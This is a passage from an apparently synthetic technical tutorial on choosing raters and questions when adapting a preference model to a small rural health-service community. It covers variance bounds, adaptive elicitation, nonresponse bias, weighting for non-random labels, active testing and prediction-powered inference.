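V measures how much the loss varies between one rater's own answers, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. For large m, the bound is close to √(2g(B/m + V/(mn))). As in the variance formula, V/(mn) approaches zero as n grows but B/m stays the same, so more answers from the same raters can't lower the bound below about √(2gB/m). For a fixed total number of judgments, the bound is lowest when each rater gives only one.

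With the district's variances (B = 0.02 and V = 0.23) and 95% confidence, the bound is 26 points for twelve raters, 10 for sixty and 6 for 600. These figures are much larger than the standard errors because the bound has to hold whatever the distribution of the losses. The bound covers only a model fixed in advance, and Barreto and colleagues' version for a trained model adds a penalty that grows with the model's complexity.

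Their main experiments used artificial raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. These raters judged about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. As in reward factorization, the model learned features shared across raters and separate weights for each rater. Accuracy on 500 new artificial users rose with the number of raters in training. With ten answers from each new user, the model predicted about 70% of their choices.

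One comparison model learned its features from data that didn't identify which rater gave each answer. It then adjusted its weights to each new user, but did no better than a model that was the same for every user. A developer who expects to adapt a source model later should therefore keep anonymous rater IDs in the source data. In a further test, which like the first involved no individual people, existing reward models simulated the users, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

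### Adaptive group elicitation

If the service can't recruit more people, it can try to choose respondents whose answers help predict everyone else's. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the paper that introduced WAPA, proposes adaptive group elicitation, a method for choosing questions and respondents together.

The method first trains two models on people who have already answered many questions. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns to predict a person's next answer from their previous ones. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a network, learns from a graph that connects each person to their demographic groups and to the answers they chose. The method then works with a new group of people in rounds:

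1. The language model simulates answers to each candidate question and calculates its expected information gain, which here means the expected fall in uncertainty about a separate set of target questions, added up over the whole group. The program picks the question with the largest gain.
2. The graph network represents each person as an embedding. The program sorts the embeddings into as many clusters as there are people it may ask, and puts the question to the person at the centre of each cluster.
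3. The program adds the real answers to the graph, and the graph network predicts how everyone else would have answered.
4. Real and predicted answers both go into the record, and the next round starts from there.

Ding and colleagues prove that greedily choosing each question together with its respondents gains at least 43% as much information as the best possible sequence, provided that extra answers never reduce the information gained and bring diminishing returns. Their method chooses the question before the respondents, which requires a further assumption and has a weaker guarantee. The proof also assumes that the program picks the most informative respondents, but in practice it picks the people at the cluster centres.

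The tests were simulations on stored answers from three American surveys. The Cooperative Election Study (CES) had 3,326 people and 30 policy questions, and OpinionQA had 2,368 people and 30 questions. Twin-2K, a panel of some 2,000 people, had 40 questions, mostly on economic preferences. Both models were trained on respondents in the South and tested on respondents in the West. In each round, the program could ask 10%, 30% or 50% of the western respondents. Each trial had 20 candidate questions and 5 target questions.

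The method outperformed the other methods on all three surveys at every budget. On CES, with a budget of 10% of people per round, its accuracy on the target questions was higher than the next best method's by a relative 17.1% after one round and 12.6% after four. It also outperformed the others with a smaller language model, and with CES respondents from the Midwest.

### How much the choice of people contributed

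The other methods in that comparison lacked the graph network, so the gains reflect both the choice of respondents and the prediction of missing answers. A separate comparison kept the graph network and changed only the choice of respondents. The table shows the percentage of target answers that the method predicted correctly after four rounds. The "hardest 5%" are the people for whom predictions improve most when the model is given their own answers.

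| People asked per round | CES, everyone | CES, hardest 5% | OpinionQA, everyone | OpinionQA, hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76.0 | 42.0 | 46.7 | 16.8 |
| 30%, at random | 78.4 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 37.7 |
| 30%, chosen by the graph | 79.0 | 69.0 | 48.4 | 41.5 |
| 50%, at random | 79.3 | 72.0 | 49.0 | 46.5 |
| 50%, chosen by the graph | 80.1 | 82.6 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| Everybody | 80.6 | 90.9 | 50.7 | 72.0 |

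Choosing respondents rather than asking people at random added only 0.4 to 0.8 points of accuracy overall. The possible improvement was small, since asking everybody on CES raised accuracy by only 4.6 points over asking nobody. At the 50% budget, asking random respondents produced 72% of that improvement and asking chosen respondents produced 89%. Much of the 12.6% gain over the best rival probably came from the graph's predictions. If the full method's accuracy with 10% of people was 76% to 79%, the best rival's was 68% to 70%, which is lower than the graph's accuracy when nobody was asked.

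People in the hardest 5% gained far more, by up to 10.6 points. But this group is defined as the people whose answers the model predicts much better after receiving some of their answers. Part of their gain may only reflect that the graph selected them more often. The gain is valuable to a developer who wants to predict each person's answers. But the health service wants the district's overall split, where errors about individuals can partly cancel out.

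The remaining comparisons help show what each part of the method contributes. Choosing questions by information gain beat choosing them at random, and its lead widened over the rounds. Without the graph's predictions, accuracy rose only modestly as answers came in. Asking a few people each round did better than predicting all the answers. Planning several rounds ahead took much more computing and brought little or no benefit.

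One rival method used the language model to fill in missing answers for each person separately, without the graph. This was not consistently more accurate than leaving the answers blank. Its predictions also often became more overconfident from round to round, especially when it could ask few people. The method treated its guesses as real answers and based later guesses on them.

The health service could make the same mistake even with a graph. Suppose it asks twelve residents about the cough and fills in answers for the other 48. Among the twelve, 35% choose the appointment, the same share as in the whole district, but 88% of the filled-in answers choose it, as in the cities. The combined figure is then 77%. If the service also counts all sixty answers as real, it will calculate a standard error of about 5 points for a result that is 42 points too high. The graph network would normally adjust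 its predictions after seeing the twelve answers, but so few may not change a pattern that it learned from thousands of people.

### Do similar people answer alike?

The graph's predictions depend on people with similar backgrounds and earlier answers continuing to agree. The evidence that demographic background alone predicts agreement is mixed. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) summarises studies on both sides. A 2023 study by Pei and Jurgens found that ratings of offensiveness and politeness varied systematically with age, gender, race and education. Another 2023 study, by Deng and colleagues, analysed eight datasets and found that characteristics like these explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

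In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues gave a model a separate layer for each demographic group. The model did no better than one without demographic information or one that assigned people to groups at random. However, they used only one characteristic at a time. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that richer combinations of characteristics help substantially to explain how annotators differ. For example, the effect of being an older woman who lives alone may not show in the averages for age, sex or household size.

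Groups of annotators can also differ greatly even when demographics explain little of the variance in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed labels of sexism in tweets. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, and demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator, a difference that would turn a 30% chance into a 70% chance.

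*Beyond Demographics* (2025), on predicting how individuals perceive texts, also finds that demographics have less influence, and cites evidence that attitudes directly related to the task matter more. The CES graph linked people to their political party and ideology as well as their age and income, which may help explain why it predicted 76% of policy answers without asking anyone. For the health service, the equivalents of party and ideology might be distance from the clinic, access to a car and quality of broadband. These are probably better than age for judging whether two residents are similar.

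The pilot contains 120 pairs of residents who answered the same question, so the service can make a rough check by comparing how often similar and dissimilar pairs agreed. The difference would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the check would detect only a strong effect.

Moving from the South to the West of the United States is also a mild test of adapting to a new community. Opinions differ between the two regions, but people answered the same survey, and being a Republican or a Democrat means much the same in both. The method can adapt when a new group contains different proportions of familiar kinds of people, but it has more trouble when the link between background and opinion changes. For example, older people in the cities might prefer to see a doctor in person, while those in the district might be the least able to drive to one. The graph would then fill in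 the wrong preference for the district's older residents, and a test on two regions with the same party system can't show how quickly real answers would correct it.

The graph also depends on earlier answers to the questions being asked, so it would have almost no data for the farmer's question about sheep dip.

### Matching people to situations

Researchers have tried several ways of choosing both the question and the annotator. According to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), a program can choose a question and then rank the annotators for it, or score every question-annotator pair, often by multiplying the question's usefulness by the annotator's performance. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* adds the choice of annotator as a separate step in the active learning loop and includes language models among the possible annotators.

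Residents' performance is a misleading measure when there is no correct answer. If the service scored residents by how often they agreed with the majority, it would send the most questions to those who agreed most often, and the 35% who want an appointment for the cough would gradually drop out of the data.

D-optimal design avoids this by favoring answers that add information the others lack. A 2026 statistical survey with the same main title as the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a method that uses this design to select conversations and annotators together. Suppose the service wants to know whether residents who live far from the clinic avoid it more than those who live nearby. With 30 answers on clinic pairs, 15 from each group, it can estimate the difference in log-odds with a standard error of about 0.75. If 27 answers come from nearby residents and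 only 3 from distant ones, the standard error is about 1.24. A rule based only on the situations can't distinguish these two sets of answers.

An earlier approach sought out people likely to disagree. In van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, the program first selects a text and then selects one person to label it. The paper compares four ways to select that person:

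- at random;
- whoever has most often given the label that is rarest so far;
- whoever has so far labelled the texts least like this one;
- whoever differs most from the other available annotators, judged by the texts they labelled and the labels they gave.

The experiments replayed stored labels. The clearest benefit came on DICES, the set of conversations rated for safety, with about 73 ratings per conversation. The best combination matched or beat a model trained on all the labels on most measures while using 38% fewer labels. But choosing the annotator at random used 37% fewer, so nearly all of the reduction came from collecting one label at a time instead of every available label on each conversation. On tweets and comments with three or four labels each, the choice of annotator made little difference because the program had few annotators to choose from.

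Selecting the most unusual annotators instead of random ones reduced the distance between predictions and answers from 0.45 to 0.37 for the tenth of annotators whom the model predicted worst. Over the whole test set, however, it increased the distance from the true split of answers from 0.10 to 0.14. By the end of training, the labels collected at random reflected the true amount of disagreement on 64% of conversations, compared with 17% for the labels from unusual annotators. The health service could use this approach to discover objections it hadn't thought of, but it would then overestimate how many residents share them.

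For the main budget, the service has less to choose than these methods assume. Each of the sixty residents will give ten answers, so the service can only decide who judges which situations. A sensible plan is to divide each kind of situation evenly between near and distant residents, and to assign people at random within those groups.

### When people decline to answer

An informative question is useless if nobody answers it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) therefore multiplies a question's expected information gain by the chance of getting an answer. A question expected to yield 0.5 bits that 40% of people answer scores 0.20, while one expected to yield 0.3 bits that 90% answer scores 0.27. The method starts with a guess about the response rate and updates it as people answer or decline.

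They tested this in a simulation in which people were asked to choose their favourite from some or all of seven options. Longer lists can be more informative but take more effort, so the program kept a separate response rate for each list length. After 100 questions, the squared error in the estimated preferences was as follows.

| How the program chose questions | Squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
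| Information gain alone | 0.0152 |
| Information gain × chance of an answer, checking every question | 0.0119 |
| The same, checking up to 80 of the 120 questions | 0.0117 |

Choosing by information gain alone was 16% worse than choosing at random, and accounting for the chance of getting an answer made it about 10% better. Fukuda and Inoue give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also model the respondents as one population with fixed preferences, which leaves out the differences between people that σr² measures.

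More importantly, when someone declines, the program leaves its estimate of the population's preferences unchanged. This is reasonable if people decline because a list is too long. But suppose 60% of the residents the service invites agree to take part, and 25% of those who agree prefer the appointment for the cough. If half of those who declined would have preferred it, the district's true share is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 50%, or 35%. The service's estimate will be ten points too low, and collecting more answers from the people who agreed will not correct it.

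The way the service collects its judgments can produce this error. If it uses an online form, the residents least likely to complete it will be those with poor broadband, who are also the most likely to prefer a phone call to a video consultation. A rule that favours people with high response rates would then ask residents with poor broadband even less often. The service could offer the same questions by phone or on paper and record who declined and how they were invited. It could also make a second, more persistent attempt to reach a random sample of those who declined, to find out whether their answers differ.

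The published tests don't show how large this problem is. In all three surveys, Ding and colleagues removed everyone with missing answers before starting, so the people in their simulations always answered.

### Who belongs, and how often to ask them

Surveys and annotation datasets come with a list of people, but the health service has to decide who belongs to the district. Suppose it has 900 permanent adult residents, of whom 35% prefer the appointment, and 300 seasonal farm workers who live in town near the clinic, of whom 60% do. If the service counts only permanent residents, 35% of the community prefers the appointment. If it counts everyone who might use the assistant, about 41% does. The service also has to decide how to count a parent who asks on behalf of a child, or a resident who asks ten times as often as the neighbours.

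Each definition implies a different list of people to invite and different weights for their answers, and statistics can't determine which definition is right. The service should choose one, preferably with people from the district, before it sees any judgments, so that nobody can pick the definition that makes the model look best. It should also decide whether to count every member equally or give frequent users more weight. If a small group of residents has most of the conversations, an assistant could do well in most conversations and still serve most residents badly.

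Small communities also have fewer people to share the work. If five projects a year each recruit sixty people from a village of 300 adults, each adult will take part once a year on average. In a city of 300,000, the same projects would reach one adult in a thousand. Methods that select representative people can concentrate the work on even fewer of them. Ding and colleagues' method limits how many people the program asks in each round but not how often it asks the same person, and tests on stored survey answers can't show whether people tire of being asked. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* proposes a recommender system that takes annotators' mood and fatigue into account, but the service would have to collect even more information from them.

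A limit on the number of judgments per person, such as the ten in the example, protects residents from repeated requests and keeps σr²/R small. In a very small community, a sample of sixty people is more informative because it covers more of the population. If the district had only 120 adults and the service drew sixty of them at random, the term for differences between people would be about half as large, and the standard error would fall from 2.7 to 2.3 points. But the service would then have asked half the adults in the district, so it should check whether their existing answers are enough before asking them new questions.

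## Checking the adapted model when its labels were not chosen at random

Once the health service has adapted its model, it wants to know the model's accuracy, meaning how often a resident picks the reply that the model scores higher. Most of the hundreds of judgments it already has are on situations that a selection rule picked because the source model seemed likely to be wrong there, so checking against them makes the adapted model look less accurate than it is.

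Suppose difficult situations make up 20% of the pool but receive 60% of the judgments, and the model is right on 60% of the difficult situations and 90% of the others. Suppose also that none of these 600 judgments were used to fit the model, which leaves out the separate problem of testing a model on its own training data.

| | Difficult | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations in the pool | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
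| Judgments, one per situation | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Model correct | 216 | 216 | 432 (72%) |
| Chance of selection | 0.36 | 0.06 | |
| Weight of each judgment | 2.8 | 16.7 | |
| Weighted number correct | 600 | 3,600 | 4,200 (84%) |

The model's raw accuracy on the labeled sample is 72%, but its accuracy over the whole pool is 84%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this difference by dividing each judgment by the chance that its situation would be selected. A difficult situation had a 36% chance, so each one in the sample represents about 2.8 in the pool, while each of the others represents about 16.7. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 600 situations drawn at random.

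Without weights, the service could also choose the wrong model. A second model that is right on 70% of the difficult situations and 87% of the others would score 76.8% on these judgments, almost five points ahead of the first. Over the whole pool, however, it would score 83.6%, slightly worse than the first.

### Giving every situation a chance

Weighting doesn't work if the selection rule always takes the top-ranked situations. The top 600 then have a selection probability of one, and the other 4,400 have a probability of zero. Dividing the sampled answers by one changes nothing, and none of them can represent the other 4,400.

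*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) describes two ways to fix such a rule. One uses a softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring situations are more likely to be picked but every situation has some chance. The other sometimes picks a situation at random and otherwise takes the top-ranked one.

The rule usually picks situations one after another and never picks the same one twice, so the probabilities change at every step. Farquhar and colleagues show that simply dividing by the probability at each step gives a biased result. They derive this weight instead:

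v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of judgments, m is the position of this pick in the sequence, and q is the rule's probability of picking this situation at that step. If every pick is random, all the weights equal 1.

Suppose the service picks at random 20% of the time. For the first of its 600 picks, the top-ranked situation has a probability of about 0.8, and each of the others has a probability of 0.2/5,000, or 0.00004. The weight is 0.12 for the top-ranked situation and 4.5 for any other. Most of the information about the whole pool therefore comes from the 120 or so random picks. The service has to save q at each pick because refitting the model changes the scores.

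Choosing questions based on earlier answers can also invalidate a margin of error. Zhao and Jun point out that their confidence bound, like many similar ones, holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on earlier answers. In the version of their method with a full guarantee, they therefore repeat all the questions from the main rounds at the end and fit the final model to the new answers. Repeating that many questions is hardly practical for a project with 600 judgments.

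### When weighting helps training

Targeted labels can distort the fitted model as well as the test. Suppose residents strongly resist going to the clinic for minor complaints, which calls for a log-odds shift of −2, and mildly resist going for anything else, which calls for −0.5. Minor complaints are a fifth of the clinic pairs but get 60% of the labels. If the correction uses a single shift for all clinic pairs, that shift will be near −1.4, although the average over the pool is −0.8. Weighting the judgments brings it back to roughly −0.8.

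A better solution is to give the correction a feature for minor complaints. It can then learn both shifts from unweighted judgments, however many of each kind the rule picked. Weights would only make the estimates noisier. For a shift that is the same everywhere, 600 judgments with the weights in the table above give an estimate about as precise as 360 unweighted ones.

Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved a linear regression, because a straight line can't fit every part of the data and the labeled examples determine which parts it fits best. They also tested neural networks with about 80,000 parameters that classified images of digits and clothing. These networks performed similarly or slightly worse with weighting, even though it removed the bias from the estimated loss.

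This happens because a flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new examples. Choosing difficult examples to label pushes the training loss up. The two errors partly cancel, and weighting removes only the second. Those networks were small image classifiers, so the result may not apply to a large pretrained preference model. But the result suggests using weights when the service fits a correction with only a few features, and leaving them out when it retrains the whole model.

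### Choosing test questions deliberately

Since weighting can remove the bias, a developer can also choose test questions deliberately, to get a more precise result from the same number of labels. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, show that the best rule picks each example with a probability proportional to the model's expected loss on it. Nobody knows that loss in advance, so they estimate it with a second model, called a surrogate. If the tested model predicts a share p and the surrogate predicts s, the expected squared error is

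(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

This is the score that WAPA used, with the surrogate in place of the reference models. The service should drop the second term when choosing what to learn from, but keep it when choosing what to test, because disagreement among residents is part of the loss it is measuring. In one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments, expected information gain, which ignores this kind of disagreement, was worse than plain entropy at choosing test examples.

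The surrogate must also make different mistakes from the model it checks. For one network trained on only 250 images of clothing, choosing test images by the network's own entropy gave a less precise result than choosing them at random. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate for that network. With full-sized training sets and an ensemble as the surrogate, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on the easier image collections and about half as many on the hardest.

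The district should expect a smaller saving, because nobody can tell in advance which residents will disagree with the majority. If the model's accuracy is 60% on difficult situations and 90% on the rest, the estimate is most precise when 29% of the judgments go to difficult situations. Six hundred judgments then give about the same precision as 706 random ones. A surrogate trained on city data would also rate the video call as safe and give it a very low probability of being picked. If the rule picked it anyway, that one judgment would get a very large weight. Kossen and colleagues guard against this by setting a minimum probability for every example.

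### Correcting predictions with a random sample

A random sample of judgments can be combined with the model's predictions for the entire pool. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average the predictions and then correct that average by the error found in the sample:

estimate = average prediction over the pool + average of (answer − prediction) in the sample

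The service can estimate the model's accuracy by averaging its predicted accuracy over the pool and correcting that average with a random sample of judgments. If the model gives its preferred reply a probability of 0.9, its predicted accuracy on that pair is 90%. Suppose these predictions average 0.90 over the pool and 0.91 over a random sample of 100 judged pairs, but the model is right on only 84 of the 100. The estimated accuracy is 0.90 + (0.84 − 0.91), or 83%. This is one point below the raw 84% because the sample contained, by chance, slightly easier pairs than the pool.

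The variance of the estimate is

variance of (answer − prediction) / n + variance of the predictions / N

where n is the size of the sample and N is the size of the pool. The second term is tiny with 5,000 situations, so the method helps if the predictions are close to the individual answers. On preference data they often can't be. Even if the model knew exactly that it was right 60% of the time on difficult pairs and 90% elsewhere, 100 judgments would do the work of only about 112.

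Poor predictions can make the result less precise than ignoring them. Suppose the service wants to know how often residents choose the more cautious reply. The source model predicts 0.1 on half of the pairs and 0.9 on the rest, but residents choose that reply half of the time whatever it predicts. With 100 judgments, the plain average has a standard error of 5.0 points and the prediction-powered estimate has one of 6.4. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a tuning parameter λ:

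estimate = average answer + λ × (average prediction over the pool − average prediction in the sample)

At λ = 0 the predictions have no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is the original one. The method chooses λ from the data to minimize the variance. Its intervals rely on large-sample theory, so they are approximate with 100 judgments.

The basic method requires a random sample of labels, or weights if some examples were more likely to be chosen than others. It also requires a model that was not trained on those labels, because a model's errors on its own training data are too small and would make the correction too small as well. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose cross-prediction for projects that need the same few labels both to train a model and to correct it. They report that it was consistently more powerful than setting aside some of the labels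 for training, and that its confidence intervals were usually more stable.

### What 100 random judgments can detect

The simplest protection is a reserved test set. Before the selection rule picks anything, the service draws situations at random from the pool, collects one judgment on each and keeps both out of training. The pilot can't serve as the test set because its answers have already influenced the correction. The table shows the tradeoffs between different test set sizes when the true accuracy is 84%.

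| Test judgments | Standard error (points) | Judgments left after the pilot and test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2 | 430 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 380 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 280 |
| 400 | 1.8 | 80 |

With 100 judgments, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 91%. If each of the sixty residents gave one or two of those judgments, lasting differences between residents, at the level assumed earlier, would raise the standard error to nearly 3.9 points.

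A test of 100 random judgments will usually reveal a serious failure. If the service expected 84% accuracy and the true figure was 70%, the result would be clearly too low about nine times in ten. A modest improvement is much harder to establish. Suppose the adapted and source models prefer different replies on 15% of pairs, and residents side with the adapted model on two thirds of those. The adapted model is then five points more accurate, but the difference measured from 100 judgments has a standard error of 3.8 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 470 random judgments. If residents sided with the adapted model on 13 of every 15 such pairs, the gain would be 11 points, and 100 judgments would be enough to detect it more than 80% of the time.

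The test can miss rare errors entirely. If the model is wrong about the majority's preference in 1% of the pool, or 50 situations, there is a 37% chance that none of them is among the 100 tested. Farm injuries and chemicals make up 5% of the pool, so the test will contain about five situations involving them. The six residents who live furthest from the clinic will give about ten answers in total, so a figure for that group would have a standard error of almost 12 points.

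A random sample from the pool cannot reveal mistakes on questions missing from it, or the preferences of people who declined to take part. Disagreement among residents limits how high accuracy can go, so the service should also measure squared error to see whether the predicted shares have improved.

The service should also use the test set sparingly. If it tries ten equally good models whose errors are unrelated and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about five or six points too high on average. Versions of one model make similar errors, so the highest score will be less inflated, but the service still needs other data to choose between them.

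### Does active choice beat random choice?

Results conflict on whether active selection beats random selection for learning language-model preferences. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent advantage for its active selection rule, but Zhao and Jun's rule beat random selection on recorded human choices. Neither study adapted a model to a new community.

The robotics paper *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* shows how much a comparison between active and random selection can depend on the rest of the method. It tested both on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each, after a few initial labels. A program supplied the answers, some of them deliberately wrong. The table covers five ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, all using expected information gain to select questions. The score reflects how quickly the model learned to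 predict new preferences.

| Way of estimating uncertainty | Active score minus random score | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF (the paper's own method) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the methods. But switching from dropout to PreferenceEKF, with active selection in both, raised the score by 0.25, twice the largest gain from active selection itself. A developer may therefore gain more by changing the method than by improving only the selection rule.

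The results also depended on the selection rule. When the program selected by disagreement or entropy instead, the active versions of the two best methods did no better than their random versions. PreferenceEKF did much worse on a pen-twirling task and a maze task when it selected by disagreement than when it selected at random. None of the five methods gained from active selection when crowd workers supplied the answers. The paper suggests this may be because a method designed for a single person can't represent several distinct patterns of preference.

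A selection rule can also waste judgments on outliers that don't help improve the model. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 prompts are so garbled that residents choose between the replies more or less at random. The model's predictions for these may stay near 0.5 no matter how many answers it receives. An entropy rule could use a whole round of 100 judgments on them, while a random draw of 100 would include about two. The nurse's check should catch most garbled prompts, but not pairs where the residents' choice depends on something missing from the model's features.

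Targeted labels may also suit only the model that chose them. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Lowell and colleagues observed that active selection ties a dataset to the algorithm that collected it, and that datasets often stay in use longer than algorithms. If the service replaces its source model next year, the old judgments will be concentrated on the weak points of a model it no longer uses. Judgments on randomly chosen examples will be as useful for the new model as they were for the old one.

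### A fair comparison within one project

The service can test its selection rule on its own residents. After the 120 pilot judgments and the 100 reserved for the test, it has 380 left:

1. Before collecting more answers, fix the selection rule, the kind of correction and the measure of success.
2. Collect 160 judgments on situations that the rule picks and 160 on situations drawn at random, in the same weeks. Give each resident a similar number of both, without saying which is which.
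3. Fit one correction to the pilot and the targeted judgments, and another to the pilot and the random ones, with the same settings.
4. Find the pairs in the pool on which the two corrected models prefer different replies, and spend the last 60 judgments on a random sample of those pairs.

The nurse needs to prepare both halves in the same way. If the service checked the wording of only the targeted pairs, it couldn't tell whether the rule or the checking had caused the difference.

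The last step makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the two models differ on 15% of pairs, and residents side with the model from the targeted judgments on two thirds of them. The 60 judgments would reveal a significant difference about two times in three, compared with about one time in five for the 100 random test judgments. To get the difference over the whole pool, the service multiplies the winning model's lead on these pairs by 0.15, so a lead of 67% to 33% becomes about five percentage points.

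The service loses little by running the comparison if the rule is no better than choosing at random, because it can still fit its final model to both halves together and measure that model on the reserved test set. If the rule is much better, the service has used 160 judgments less efficiently than it could have. One district's result may also be due to chance differences between the situations in each half. A developer who works with ten districts could repeat the comparison in each and average the results, which would reduce the standard error by a factor of about three.
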